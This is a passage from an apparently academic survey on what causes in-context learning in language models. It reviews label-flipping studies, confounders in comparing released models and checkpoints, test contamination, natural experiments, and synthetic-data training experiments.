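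Researchers disagree about scale partly because they have different interventions in mind. Wei and colleagues class the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as a small model because flipped labels only reduce it to guessing. Pan and colleagues found that the same model, given 16 demonstrations, did as well with numbers for labels as with correct natural labels. So it could learn a new pairing of inputs and labels but not override one it already knew. Threshold measures add to the confusion because they can miss large effects. If the criterion is falling below 50%, a model whose score drops from 90% to 55% under flipped labels counts as a failure, even though the new pairing has strongly affected its answers.

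Differences between models explain some of the rest. Pan and colleagues saw little learning of this kind in small models, but 3- and 4-billion-parameter models now learn foo and bar. This suggests that parameter count was a proxy for other things, such as the amount and quality of training. The tasks also differ, however. Gao and Gao used simple distinctions between short sentences, while Pan and colleagues also averaged over harder datasets. Nobody has run old and new models through the same series of prompts on the same tasks, so it is uncertain how much each factor contributes.

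Larger models do not always learn more from the prompt. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, had models identify the emotions in social media posts. Even with correctly labelled demonstrations, the models' answers were closer to those they gave with random labels than to the true labels, and this effect was stronger in larger models. Readers often disagree about whether a post expresses sadness or pessimism, so the annotators' choices are hard to infer from a few examples, and larger models may have stronger priors. The contrast with the foo and bar results is probably due more to the task than to the models.

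De Wynter's findings on wording are compatible with those of Niu and colleagues because the two studies varied different things. De Wynter found that the wording of the instructions matters little once there are many demonstrations. Niu and colleagues, like Ghosh and colleagues, found that the familiarity of the tokens in the examples matters a good deal.

A deeper disagreement is about what should count as learning. De Wynter requires a learner to handle inputs unlike its examples, and criticizes in-context learning for failing to do so. But the conventional methods de Wynter ran for comparison also got worse on such inputs in all but one task. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning did no better than in-context learning when the test strings came from an altered grammar, and that both could handle only the smallest alteration. A standard that rules out in-context learning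 for this brittleness would also rule out much of ordinary machine learning.

Pan and colleagues raise the possibility that a model that succeeds with meaningless labels is matching the pattern in the prompt to some concept from pretraining, such as "sort these into two kinds", which would be an advanced form of task recognition. No change of labels can rule this out, and the distinction between task recognition and task learning then depends on how broadly one describes what the model already knew. Evidence from inside the network may help, and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports distinct attention heads for the two. For a causal claim, the practical course is to specify exactly what the model cannot have known beforehand: the answer, the pairing of classes with labels, the classes themselves, or the kind of rule. Using foo and bar as labels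 rules out prior knowledge of the pairing, and using the private messages also rules out prior knowledge of the two classes. Perhaps no prompt made of familiar tokens rules out prior knowledge of the kind of rule.

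## Comparing existing models and checkpoints

Researchers who cannot pay for their own training runs can compare models that others have trained. Running the same few-shot prompts on fifty free models takes days. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can follow one model as it learns. In both cases, the models or checkpoints differ in many ways, and researchers have to work out afterwards which differences affect in-context learning.

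### What differs between released models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models, which are models without fine-tuning after pretraining. Four of them have nearly the same number of parameters:

| Model | Date of training | Parameters | Tokens of training text | What is known about the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
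| Pythia 6.9B | October 2022 | 6.9 billion | 0.3 trillion | The Pile, a set of curated collections |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | mostly web text |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | January 2024 | 7 billion | 4 trillion | includes instruction data |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | mix chosen by its effect on benchmark scores |

Comparing Qwen 1.5 with Llama 2 would not isolate the effect of instruction data in the corpus on in-context learning, because the models differ in other ways. Qwen's developers also used twice as much text and worked half a year later, so they could draw on newer research. The two models also have different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If one tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, its 500th token comes later in the document, so a token-loss difference does not measure quite the same thing in both models. Comparing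 tuned models with base models adds another difference, since instruction tuning helps models with meaningless labels and hurts them with flipped ones.

Neither size nor release date summarizes these differences between models well. Llama 3 8B scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, and the two took similar amounts of computation to train. When Ghosh and colleagues tested models on strings from invented grammars, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model learned better from its prompt than the 12-billion-parameter one, and Llama 2 7B learned better than the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

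Comparing existing models can easily make a factor look more important than it is, as the mix of training languages shows. Among the models Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared, those trained on both English and Chinese text beat the mainly English ones at equal computation, by 9 points on a knowledge test and 12 on mathematical word problems. This gap could be mistaken for a benefit of bilingual training, but it nearly vanished after every model had received the same practice at that kind of test, an adjustment discussed below.

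### A corpus that only seems to help

Suppose the group finds ten models, five trained on corpus A and five on corpus B. Small models score 40% and large ones 70%, whichever corpus they were trained on.

| | Small models | Large models | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 4 at 40% | 1 at 70% | (4 × 40 + 70) / 5 = 46% |
| Corpus B | 1 at 40% | 4 at 70% | (40 + 4 × 70) / 5 = 64% |

Models trained on corpus B average 18 points higher only because they tend to be larger. Comparing models of the same size gives a difference of zero for both small and large models. Giving each size the same weight within each corpus also removes the difference, and both averages become 55%.

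This works only because each corpus has at least one model of each size. If every A model were small and every B model large, we could not separate the effect of corpus from the effect of size. A regression that assumed some relation between size and score might still produce an estimate, but it would depend on that assumption. Models also differ in the amount and mix of their training text, tokenizer, release date, instruction tuning and exposure to test-like material. Including size, that makes seven factors. Even if each had only two values, there would be 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 combinations, more than twice the number of models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study.

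### Models that share a corpus or an ancestor

The models in a comparison are also not necessarily independent. The 56 base models include eight Pythia models, but for a claim about corpora these are closer to one observation than to eight, because their developers trained them all on the same data, the Pile. Any feature of the Pile that helps in-context learning would affect all eight, as would any unrelated problem with the Pythia recipe.

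A standard formula from survey statistics gives a feel for the loss. If n models fall into families of m members each, and scores within a family have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent models is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 models in four families of five and a correlation of 0.8 within each family, the effective sample size is 20 / 4.2, or about 4.8. A researcher who treats the models as 20 independent observations will report a margin of error that is far too small. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoid this by clustering their standard errors by family.

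Model families can also be related to each other. GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, was trained on the Pile, as the Pythia models were, so a study of corpora should group them together. Alpaca and Vicuna are both versions of Meta's LLaMA, with Alpaca fine-tuned on data from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Vicuna on data from ChatGPT. A table that lists LLaMA, Alpaca, Vicuna and text-davinci-003 as four models therefore contains only two lineages, and those two are not fully independent.

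### Test material in the training data

Of all the factors that vary between models, exposure to the test most directly undermines few-shot accuracy as a measure of in-context learning, because what a model learned in training can look like learning from the prompt. Researchers have long worried about test questions leaking into training text. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) consider the broader problem that the training text may contain other worked examples of the same task. A model trained on thousands of labelled film reviews is not learning the task from the two in its prompt, even if the review in the query was not in its training data.

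Outsiders can seldom search a model's training text, so Li and Flanigan used dates instead. They paired each of 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to Vicuna, with each of 16 classification datasets, for a total of 192 pairs. In 136 pairs, the dataset came out before the developers had finished collecting the model's training text, so the model might have seen it. In the other 56, the dataset came out afterwards. For each pair, Li and Flanigan checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label.

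Models beat this baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without demonstrations. Li and Flanigan then excluded the later pairs in which they got the model to produce training examples for the task, which suggests that it had been trained on the task. Of the remaining 51 pairs, only one showed a statistically significant improvement over the baseline.

This comparison has the same weakness as the invented one above. Going by the dates Li and Flanigan list, about half of the 56 later pairs come from the four models with the oldest training data, which were also among the weakest. Li and Flanigan therefore repeated the comparison within each model, and the difference persisted. The datasets still differ, though, and the newer tasks, which include judging statements in legal wills and spotting metaphors in headlines, may be harder than sorting film reviews. To check,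 Li and Flanigan plotted fine-tuned models' performance on each dataset against its release year and found no relation (R² = 0.001). This rules out a general rise in difficulty, but a task that is easy to learn from thousands of examples can still be hard to learn from a handful.

Release dates can also mislead because a model may have been trained on a dataset before its release. The creators of a dataset on monetary policy tested GPT-3 on it before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used those queries in later training. They describe the date method as good at catching contamination but prone to false alarms.

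Their direct inspection of training data gave mixed evidence. Alpaca's fine-tuning set contained eight examples of a film-review task, and Alpaca beat LLaMA on that task by 14.6 points. But it also gained 24.2 points on a task for which they found no examples.

Restricting a study to datasets newer than the model rules out exposure to the published data, but not to similar tasks. It may also wrongly exclude the familiar tasks on which demonstrations help most. The near-total failure on clean datasets is best read as specific to the models and datasets tested, since other models did better than chance on Kossen and colleagues' private messages.

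### Giving every model the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that developers will prepare models for popular tests regardless of objections, and argue that the fair way to compare models is therefore to prepare them all equally. This preparation, which they call training on the test task, need not involve leaked questions. For example, a developer may add question-and-answer data to the corpus or choose a mix of text that raises benchmark scores.

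They used two benchmarks, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems, with five demonstrations in each prompt. To separate the date of a model from the computation spent on it, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c<sub>e</sub>) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing and C is the computation, estimated as six times the parameters times the tokens. The threshold c<sub>e</sub> is the point where models begin to beat guessing, and α is the slope after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal computation. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

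They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the extra training, often rising from chance-level accuracy.

Changing the question format showed that the newer models had mostly become better at picking a letter, and did not necessarily know more. In a cloze evaluation, the researcher leaves out the lettered options and checks which answer the model finds most probable as a continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, but an advantage of 11 to 12 points appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice.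 On MMLU, the newer models' advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers switched from multiple choice to cloze.

The adjustment gives every model the same extra training, but some models have already had practice, so it makes them equal only if practice eventually stops helping and every model gets enough to reach that point. Older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which suggests that they had enough practice for those benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the adjustment only reduced the newer models' lead from 3.6 points to 2.4. The practice questions mostly had four options, and after Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four, the remaining lead was no longer significant.

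Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Benchmarks that had ranked the models differently now mostly agreed. The table of scores also became nearly rank one, meaning that most of it could be reproduced from one number per model and one per benchmark.

Comparing models after fine-tuning can hide differences in their in-context learning, because fine-tuning puts the task into the weights and leaves little to learn from the prompt. In Ghosh and colleagues' grammar experiments, enough fine-tuning erased the wide differences that the models had shown in context. A researcher who looked only at the adjusted scores would conclude that the models were equally good and miss the difference in question. Zhang and colleagues present the adjusted score as a measure of what a model can achieve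 after adaptation, and regard direct testing as still useful for measuring how the model performs as it is.

Equal training can also remove part of a real effect. If paired pages improve few-shot accuracy partly by teaching models to answer in a given format, then format practice is a mediator, and giving it to every model hides that part of the effect. A more suitable adjustment would be for the group to train every model on the answer format with unrelated tasks, then measure the gain from demonstrations with meaningless labels. The group should also report the scores from before the adjustment. The format training might itself teach models something about using demonstrations, so the unrelated tasks should come one at a time, without worked examples before them.

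### Comparing questions within one model

Researchers can avoid differences between models by comparing how the same model answers different questions. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, did this with arithmetic. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, then asked GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and two smaller models to add and multiply numbers below 100. Each model's size, tokenizer and training were the same for every question, and only the numbers differed.

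GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, and 24 appears more often in the Pile. With two demonstrations, its overall accuracy on multiplication was 25.5%, but accuracy was 69 points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. For addition, the gap was 29 points. Even the rare numbers occur millions of times, so the model was certainly trained on them.

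The result is relevant to in-context learning because the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers depends on the demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the gap was only 13 points for multiplication, and two demonstrations widened it by 56 points. Most likely, the demonstrations showed GPT-J what kind of answer to give, and it could then supply products it already knew. But the pattern was similar when Razeghi and colleagues replaced "plus" with "#", so that the model had to infer the operation from the prompt. With four demonstrations, GPT-J got 22% of these sums right, with a gap of 35 points.

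Frequency may still not be the cause. People write small and round numbers more often, and these are also easier to multiply, so the size and roundness of the numbers could explain both their frequency and the model's accuracy. Razeghi and colleagues say that they make no causal claim and may have missed confounders. To test whether memorized answers explained the correlation, they left out the combinations of numbers on which the model scored above 85%, and the correlation remained. This filter is rough because it selects problems by the model's accuracy, so it would also discard problems the model can work out.

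Comparing questions therefore avoids confounders between models but introduces new ones between questions. Some of the new confounders are easier to control, because a researcher can match numbers for size and roundness before comparing frequent numbers with rare ones. A direct test would have to change how often a number occurs in the training text.

### Comparing checkpoints of one run

Checkpoints of a single run share their size, tokenizer and developer, and usually their mix of text. They differ in how much training they have had, and nearly all abilities improve with training. Suppose that few-shot accuracy at four checkpoints is 50, 58, 66 and 71%, and that the score on a spelling test is 30, 45, 58 and 70%. The correlation is above 0.99, but it does not show that spelling ability produces in-context learning, because further training could have improved both.

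Much of the agreement between abilities across models and checkpoints comes from general progress in training. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) plots the performance of checkpoints from the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter OpenLLaMA models against their pretraining loss. Models of different sizes began to succeed at about the same loss and then improved along similar curves, both with few-shot prompts and after fine-tuning. Two abilities that both depend on loss will improve together even if neither affects the other. Matching timing is stronger evidence of a link when both changes are abrupt, as when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form while token-loss difference jumped, but a third change at the same moment could still produce both.

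One improvement is to compare changes between successive checkpoints instead of levels. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this for task recognition and task learning in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. They tested 11 models, including six sizes of Pythia, on 16 datasets, at 16 checkpoints and the end of training. They measured recognition by accuracy with random labels, and learning by accuracy with symbols as labels. They counted it as competition when one rose and the other fell between two checkpoints, each by more than a point. They measured the intensity of competition by dividing the loss in one ability by the gain in the other.

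In some models, recognition and learning moved in opposite directions more than half the time. Models with stronger competition between the two also tended to have lower final few-shot accuracy (correlation −0.59), with two clear exceptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that managing this competition could be crucial for improving in-context learning.

Their evidence that the two scores often move in opposite directions does not show that one ability suppresses the other. Two scores that fluctuate independently around a plateau will also move in opposite directions about half the time, or somewhat less if one ignores small changes. The frequency also depends heavily on the spacing of checkpoints. For Pythia 6.9B, it was 12.5% with 8 checkpoints, 37.5% with 16 and 53% with 32, while for MiniCPM-2B it fell from 62.5% to 37.5%.

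The correlation with final accuracy has the problems of any comparison between models. At −0.59, it would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance even if all 11 models were independent, and six of them share a corpus. Among those six, competition mostly declines with size, and larger models also tend to be more accurate, so size may well explain both the lower competition and the higher accuracy.

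Wang and colleagues also look for causes of the competition by comparing pairs of models. They use one pair, MiniCPM-2B and Pythia 2.8B, to show the effect of more training text and also the effect of saving high-quality labelled data for the end of training. The two models differ in both respects, and in others, so comparing them cannot isolate either effect.

Their most practical result comes from combining two checkpoints of Pythia 1B, the one best at recognition and the one best at learning, each with its own kind of prompt. Together these scored 56%, compared with 45% for the final model alone. But two randomly chosen checkpoints combined in the same way scored 53%, so most of the gain came from combining predictions and prompts, and relatively little from choosing the checkpoint best at each ability.

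### Natural experiments

In what economists call a natural experiment, circumstances assign a treatment almost as well as a researcher could. The usual example in a training run is the order of the data, because developers shuffle the corpus, which randomizes when a model is trained on a given page.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used this to measure how much reading a text improves a model's ability to predict that same text. Comparing the loss before and after is not enough, since the model is improving at all texts in the meantime. They therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the improvement on texts the model never trains on:

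effect = (improvement on texts just read) − (improvement on texts never read)

Suppose the loss on a batch falls from 2.60 to 2.45 nats when the model trains on it, while the loss on texts the model has not trained on falls from 2.55 to 2.50. The effect of training on the batch is then 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 nats. The two groups can start at different losses, which is useful because developers may remove duplicates from the training text but not from the held-out texts.

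The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not been trained on the batch, it would have improved as much on the batch as it did on the texts it was not trained on. Shuffling the training data makes this assumption plausible. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They tracked about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 texts not used in training at 96 points in the first pass over the corpus. Larger models memorized more and retained it longer, while the smallest retained nothing detectable. The immediate effect of training on a text was strongest early in training and rose and fell with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At the end of the pass, however, memorization was strongest for the most recent texts.

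Even among the Pythia models, whether training order appears to matter depends on the outcome measured. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced these models, counted a text as memorized only if the model could continue it word for word, and found no effect of order. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) follows selected sequences through training and reports that Pythia 1B memorized many of them early.

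The same design is much harder to apply to in-context learning, because memorization is specific to a text, while in-context learning is an ability of the whole model. When a model trains on one batch, texts in other batches can serve as a comparison. If training on a glossary improves the model's ability to learn from demonstrations, the improvement may extend to every task, leaving no unaffected tasks for comparison.

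The group could try treating tasks as the units. Suppose the model reads its first Welsh–English word lists at step 40,000 and never reads any for Breton. The group could compare the gain from demonstrations in the two languages before and after that step. This would require several assumptions:

- Reading the Welsh lists must not help with Breton. If it does, subtracting the Breton improvement removes part of the effect, and the more general the ability, the more it removes.
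- The two languages must otherwise have improved in parallel. This is doubtful if one is easier, and trends that are parallel in accuracy may not be parallel in log-likelihood.
- No similar Welsh material may have come earlier, for instance in a phrasebook under another name.
- The change must be large enough to detect. Shuffling spreads word lists thinly through the whole run, and a single batch in Pythia's training is one of 143,000.

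Even if all these conditions held, the estimate would apply mostly to Welsh, and the lists might have taught the model Welsh vocabulary without changing how well it learns from demonstrations. Switching to a different mix of text partway through training is a bigger change, but developers choose when to switch, and the switch affects every task at once.

Researchers can compare versions of a model in a similar way. Li and Flanigan found that from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, accuracy rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on newer ones. They argue that a general benefit from instruction tuning would have raised accuracy on both. This is effectively a difference-in-differences design, and it assumes that such a benefit would have been equally large for old and new datasets.

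The closest thing to a ready-made corpus experiment is a pair of models that one developer trained in the same way on two versions of a corpus. Pythia includes such pairs, with one series trained on the original Pile and another on the Pile without duplicates. Paired models have the same size, architecture and tokenizer. But the corpus without duplicates is smaller, so training on the same number of tokens took about one and a half passes through it. The two series therefore differ in the number of passes over the corpus as well as in the number of duplicates.

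## Training small models on artificial data

Researchers who want more control than existing models allow can write a program that generates training text with exactly the properties they choose. They then change one setting in the program, train a new network from scratch on the output of each version, and test every network for in-context learning.

The design also takes little compute, because artificial data can be simple enough for a tiny network to learn. Some of these transformers have fewer than a million parameters, compared with 6.9 billion in a mid-sized Pythia model, so researchers can train several networks per condition, each from a different random seed. Since researchers know everything in the training data, they can write a test that the network cannot pass from memory.

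### Documents with a hidden topic

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that ordinary documents are coherent. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so anyone who recognizes it as a biography can guess what sort of word comes next. A model that learns during training to infer the kind of document may do the same with a prompt that pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian".

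To test this, Xie and colleagues generated documents with hidden Markov models, which move through a series of unseen states, such as "name" and "nationality", and produce a token at each one. A table gives the probability of moving from each state to every other, and they call each such table a concept. They generated each document from one of five concepts, picked at random, and produced 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in all. Each prompt contained up to 64 short demonstrations from a single concept. Joining the demonstrations with a separator created abrupt jumps that are rare in the training documents.

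An ideal predictor would handle such a prompt by weighing the concepts:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts. Suppose there are only two, initially equally probable, and each demonstration is four times as likely under the first. After three demonstrations, the odds are 4³ = 64 to 1 in favor of the first concept, and the prediction comes almost entirely from it. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough demonstrations this predictor reaches the lowest possible error rate, provided each demonstration reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins obscure.

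Much as the theory predicts, the trained networks did better with more demonstrations and with longer ones. With 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 4-layer transformer got 60% right and a 16-layer one 85%, averaged over five training runs. When the training documents all came from one concept, accuracy no longer rose with the number of demonstrations. It also did not rise when the program moved between tokens at random, although the training data then contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The improvement therefore depended on the mixture of concepts, and a variety of token pairs was not enough to produce it.

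The networks failed on prompts from five new concepts, a test they could not pass from memory. They could tell which of five familiar concepts a prompt followed, but could not learn a new one from a prompt. Training on the mixture of concepts therefore produced task recognition.

### Images that come in clusters

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested for task learning using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence consists of eight images, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the transformer has to predict. Every character keeps the same label throughout training, so the transformer can succeed by memorizing the labels.

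Chan and colleagues mainly varied the share of bursty sequences. In a bursty sequence, the query's character occurs three times among the eight images, so the network can also find the label in the context. Another character occurs three times too, which stops the network from just giving the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the images are chosen at random, so the context seldom helps. They separately varied the number of characters from 100 to 1,600.

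Each test prompt contained four images each of two characters held out of training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to them at random for every prompt. The network could not answer from memory, because it had not seen these characters in training and had learned 0 and 1 only as labels for other characters. Chance accuracy was 50%. A second test measured memory alone. It used characters from training with their usual labels, and the context contained no example of the query's character. Chance accuracy on that test was 1 in 1,600.

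As burstiness and the number of characters increased, accuracy on the new characters rose and accuracy on the memory test fell. In-context learning required both a bursty corpus and many characters. It also grew stronger when a character's label could change between sequences but stayed the same within each one, and when the images of each character varied more.

In natural language, a few words are very common and most are rare. Chan and colleagues imitated this with a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of the character at rank x is proportional to 1/x<sup>α</sup>. They used 12,800 characters, including rotated and mirrored ones. At α = 0 all characters are equally common, at α = 1 the top ten make up 29% of the images, and at α = 3 the top three make up 97%. With equal frequencies, the network showed strong in-context learning but memorized no labels. Greater skew weakened in-context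 learning and strengthened memory of the common characters. Near α = 1, the same network was good at both in-context learning and remembering common characters. Natural languages have roughly this value too, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

These experiments measure whether a network relies on the context or on its memory, not whether it could learn the other strategy. Both strategies give the right answer on bursty training sequences, but on the test the network has to favour the context. Chan and colleagues showed that a bursty corpus with many rare classes makes a transformer rely on the context.

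The network's design also mattered, but its effect differed between experiments. Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one item at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. These never did better than guessing on the new characters. On Xie and colleagues' documents, however, a recurrent network scored 96%, more than any of the transformers. Xie and colleagues suggest that its similarity to a hidden Markov model helped. Running only one of these experiments could have led to a wrong conclusion about recurrent networks in general.

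### Regression problems by the thousand

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines how many different training tasks a model needs to learn in context. Each task is a list of eight numbers, w. Each input x is also a list of eight numbers, and its answer is y = w · x plus a little noise. A training sequence contains 16 such pairs from one task. The program draws M tasks at the start and reuses them throughout training. The experiment varies M but keeps the total number of training sequences at 128 million, so a larger M means fewer sequences for each task.

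The test uses newly drawn tasks, which have practically no chance of matching an old one. Raventós and colleagues could also calculate what two ideal predictors would answer. One knows only the M training tasks and averages them, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the task's total squared error on the demonstrations and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other allows for any task at all and uses ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line:

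ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)<sup>−1</sup>Xᵀy

An invented example shows how much the two predictors can differ. Each task is a single slope, the training tasks are the slopes 1 and 3, and σ² is 0.25. The prompt contains the points (1, 2) and (2, 4.4). Slope 1 has a total squared error of 1 + 5.76 = 6.76, and slope 3 has 1 + 2.56 = 3.56. This difference makes slope 3 about 600 times as probable as slope 1, so the memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 3.0. Ridge regression estimates (2 + 8.8) / (5 + 0.25) = 2.06, which fits the points far better.

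With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched the memorizing predictor's. It did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its answers moved towards those of ridge regression, and it crossed a threshold between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup> tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Below the threshold, training on more sequences from the same tasks eventually made the model worse at new tasks. Above it, the extra sequences made the model better at new tasks, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

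The threshold depends on the model and how it is trained. It lay between 2<sup>11</sup> and 2<sup>12</sup> tasks for a smaller transformer, and roughly doubled each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the length of the lists. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, lowered it. Azizian and Hasan point to later work in which the number of tasks required varies greatly between set-ups, so there is no reason to expect language models to need 20,000 tasks. The finding that adding data and adding variety can have opposite effects is more likely to apply to other set-ups.

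### An ability that appears and then fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued most of their runs to 50 million steps. They made every training sequence bursty, so that a network could always find the answer in the context. Accuracy with reassigned labels peaked some time after 500,000 steps and then declined, while the training loss kept falling and the network's memory of the labels slowly improved. The same happened when they replaced the images with groups of token representations from the LLaMA language models.

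This makes the stopping point part of any claim about causes. Suppose two corpora give these scores:

| | After 0.5 million steps | After 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 90% | 55% |
| Corpus B | 75% | 70% |

Corpus A is better for in-context learning early in training but worse later, so a researcher's conclusion depends on when they stop training.

The numbers in the table are invented, but Singh and colleagues found that a setting can affect the height of the peak, its timing and the decline in different ways. Increasing the images per character from 10 to 20 raised the peak and made the decline steeper, while increasing the number of characters raised the peak and made the decline gentler. A Zipfian distribution with α = 1 delayed the peak considerably, and with α = 2 in-context learning never appeared. A single score at the end of training would not show most of this, so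 researchers should test at many points during training and publish the whole curve.

The regression experiments show a similar pattern. When there were too few tasks, the transformer's answers first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it, towards the memorizing predictor. The time to this turning point grew roughly in proportion to M<sup>0.47</sup>, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks nearly doubled it. Well above the threshold number of tasks, Raventós and colleagues saw no turn within 2 million steps. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports fading on Omniglot with differently constructed sequences, which contained only two examples and drew on 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones. Fading occurred there even without noise added to the images, whereas in the paper's synthetic experiment it did not occur without noise.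 Fading is therefore not specific to one implementation, but it does not occur in every experiment.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the parts of the network that use the context compete for space with the parts that store labels. In wider networks, which have more room, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more gently. To test whether width improves in-context learning directly, they trained networks on sequences that could be solved only from context, and width gave no consistent benefit. Width did help on sequences that could be solved only from memory. This favours the competition account, though they call the evidence preliminary. Penalizing large weights prevented the decline for as long as they trained, but those networks memorized almost nothing.

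### The shape of the training distribution

Two corpora can contain the same number of tasks and differ in how those tasks are spread out. Azizian and Hasan's trade-off between picking out the right task and generalizing from few tasks concerns this spread. For a prompt with T examples of a task θ*, they prove that an ideal predictor's error in identifying the task is at most roughly proportional to

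log(1/π(θ*)) / T

where π(θ*) is the density of the training distribution at that task. The rarer the task was in training, the more examples the predictor needs. Under a normal distribution, doubling the distance of an already extreme task from the centre makes the numerator about four times as large. Under a heavy-tailed alternative, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, doubling the distance adds only about 2.8, so unusual tasks are much easier to identify. The cost is that a heavy-tailed distribution takes more training tasks to learn.

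They checked this by training transformers on regression tasks drawn from distributions with equal variance but different tails, then testing them on tasks increasingly far from the centre. With unlimited training tasks, the normal distribution worked best for nearby tasks and the heavy-tailed ones for distant tasks. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. In a separate experiment, they varied how strongly each sequence depended on its distant past. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when this dependence was strong but barely changed it when the dependence was weak.

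Azizian and Hasan see their trade-off in the Omniglot results too, but the results match their theory only loosely. In their theory, a heavy tail means that some tasks have extreme parameters, whereas in Chan and colleagues' Zipfian corpora it means that some characters are much rarer than others. Any increase in skew weakened in-context learning in those corpora. Moderate skew did improve the network's ability to combine in-context learning with memory and, in Singh and colleagues' runs, made in-context learning last longer.

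*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) makes the much broader claim that good next-token prediction leads to in-context learning as a matter of mathematics. The lowest loss any model can reach at a given position is the remaining uncertainty about the next token, given all the earlier ones. If a source has the same statistics at every position, this uncertainty cannot grow as the context gets longer, so a well-trained model's loss must fall or stay level.

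Whether the loss falls over a sequence or stays level depends on the data. In a corpus of flips from one biased coin, earlier flips add nothing to what the model learned in training, so its loss stays level. If each sequence comes from a different coin, the loss falls because the early flips help to show which coin it is. With a great many coins, the extra loss from not knowing the coin's bias approaches 1/(2ℓ) nats after ℓ flips. That is 0.010 nats at flip 50 and 0.001 at flip 500, so the token-loss difference is 0.009 nats. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers whose loss curves came close to the calculated ones.

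Riechers and colleagues measure the fall in loss on sequences of the same kind as the training data, and they leave unfamiliar kinds to later work. Their theorem gives no reason to expect that a network will label characters it has never seen, so it is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that in-context learning emerges only with the right data. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a positive token-loss difference, meaning a lower loss at token 500 than at token 50. If each token depends only on the one before it, a well-trained model's loss reaches its final level after a single token, so the difference is zero. The difference is positive only if the tokens after the fiftieth still reduce the uncertainty about what follows, as they do in most long documents.

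### One setting, several properties

Changing one setting in a program can change several properties of the data. When Chan and colleagues raised the share of bursty sequences, the answer appeared in the context more often, each context contained fewer different characters, and exact repetition increased. If the program picks each image independently from a character's 20 drawings, at least one of the three earlier drawings is identical to the query in about 14% of bursty sequences (1 − (19/20)³). The experiment shows that the setting has an effect, but any of these properties might be responsible.

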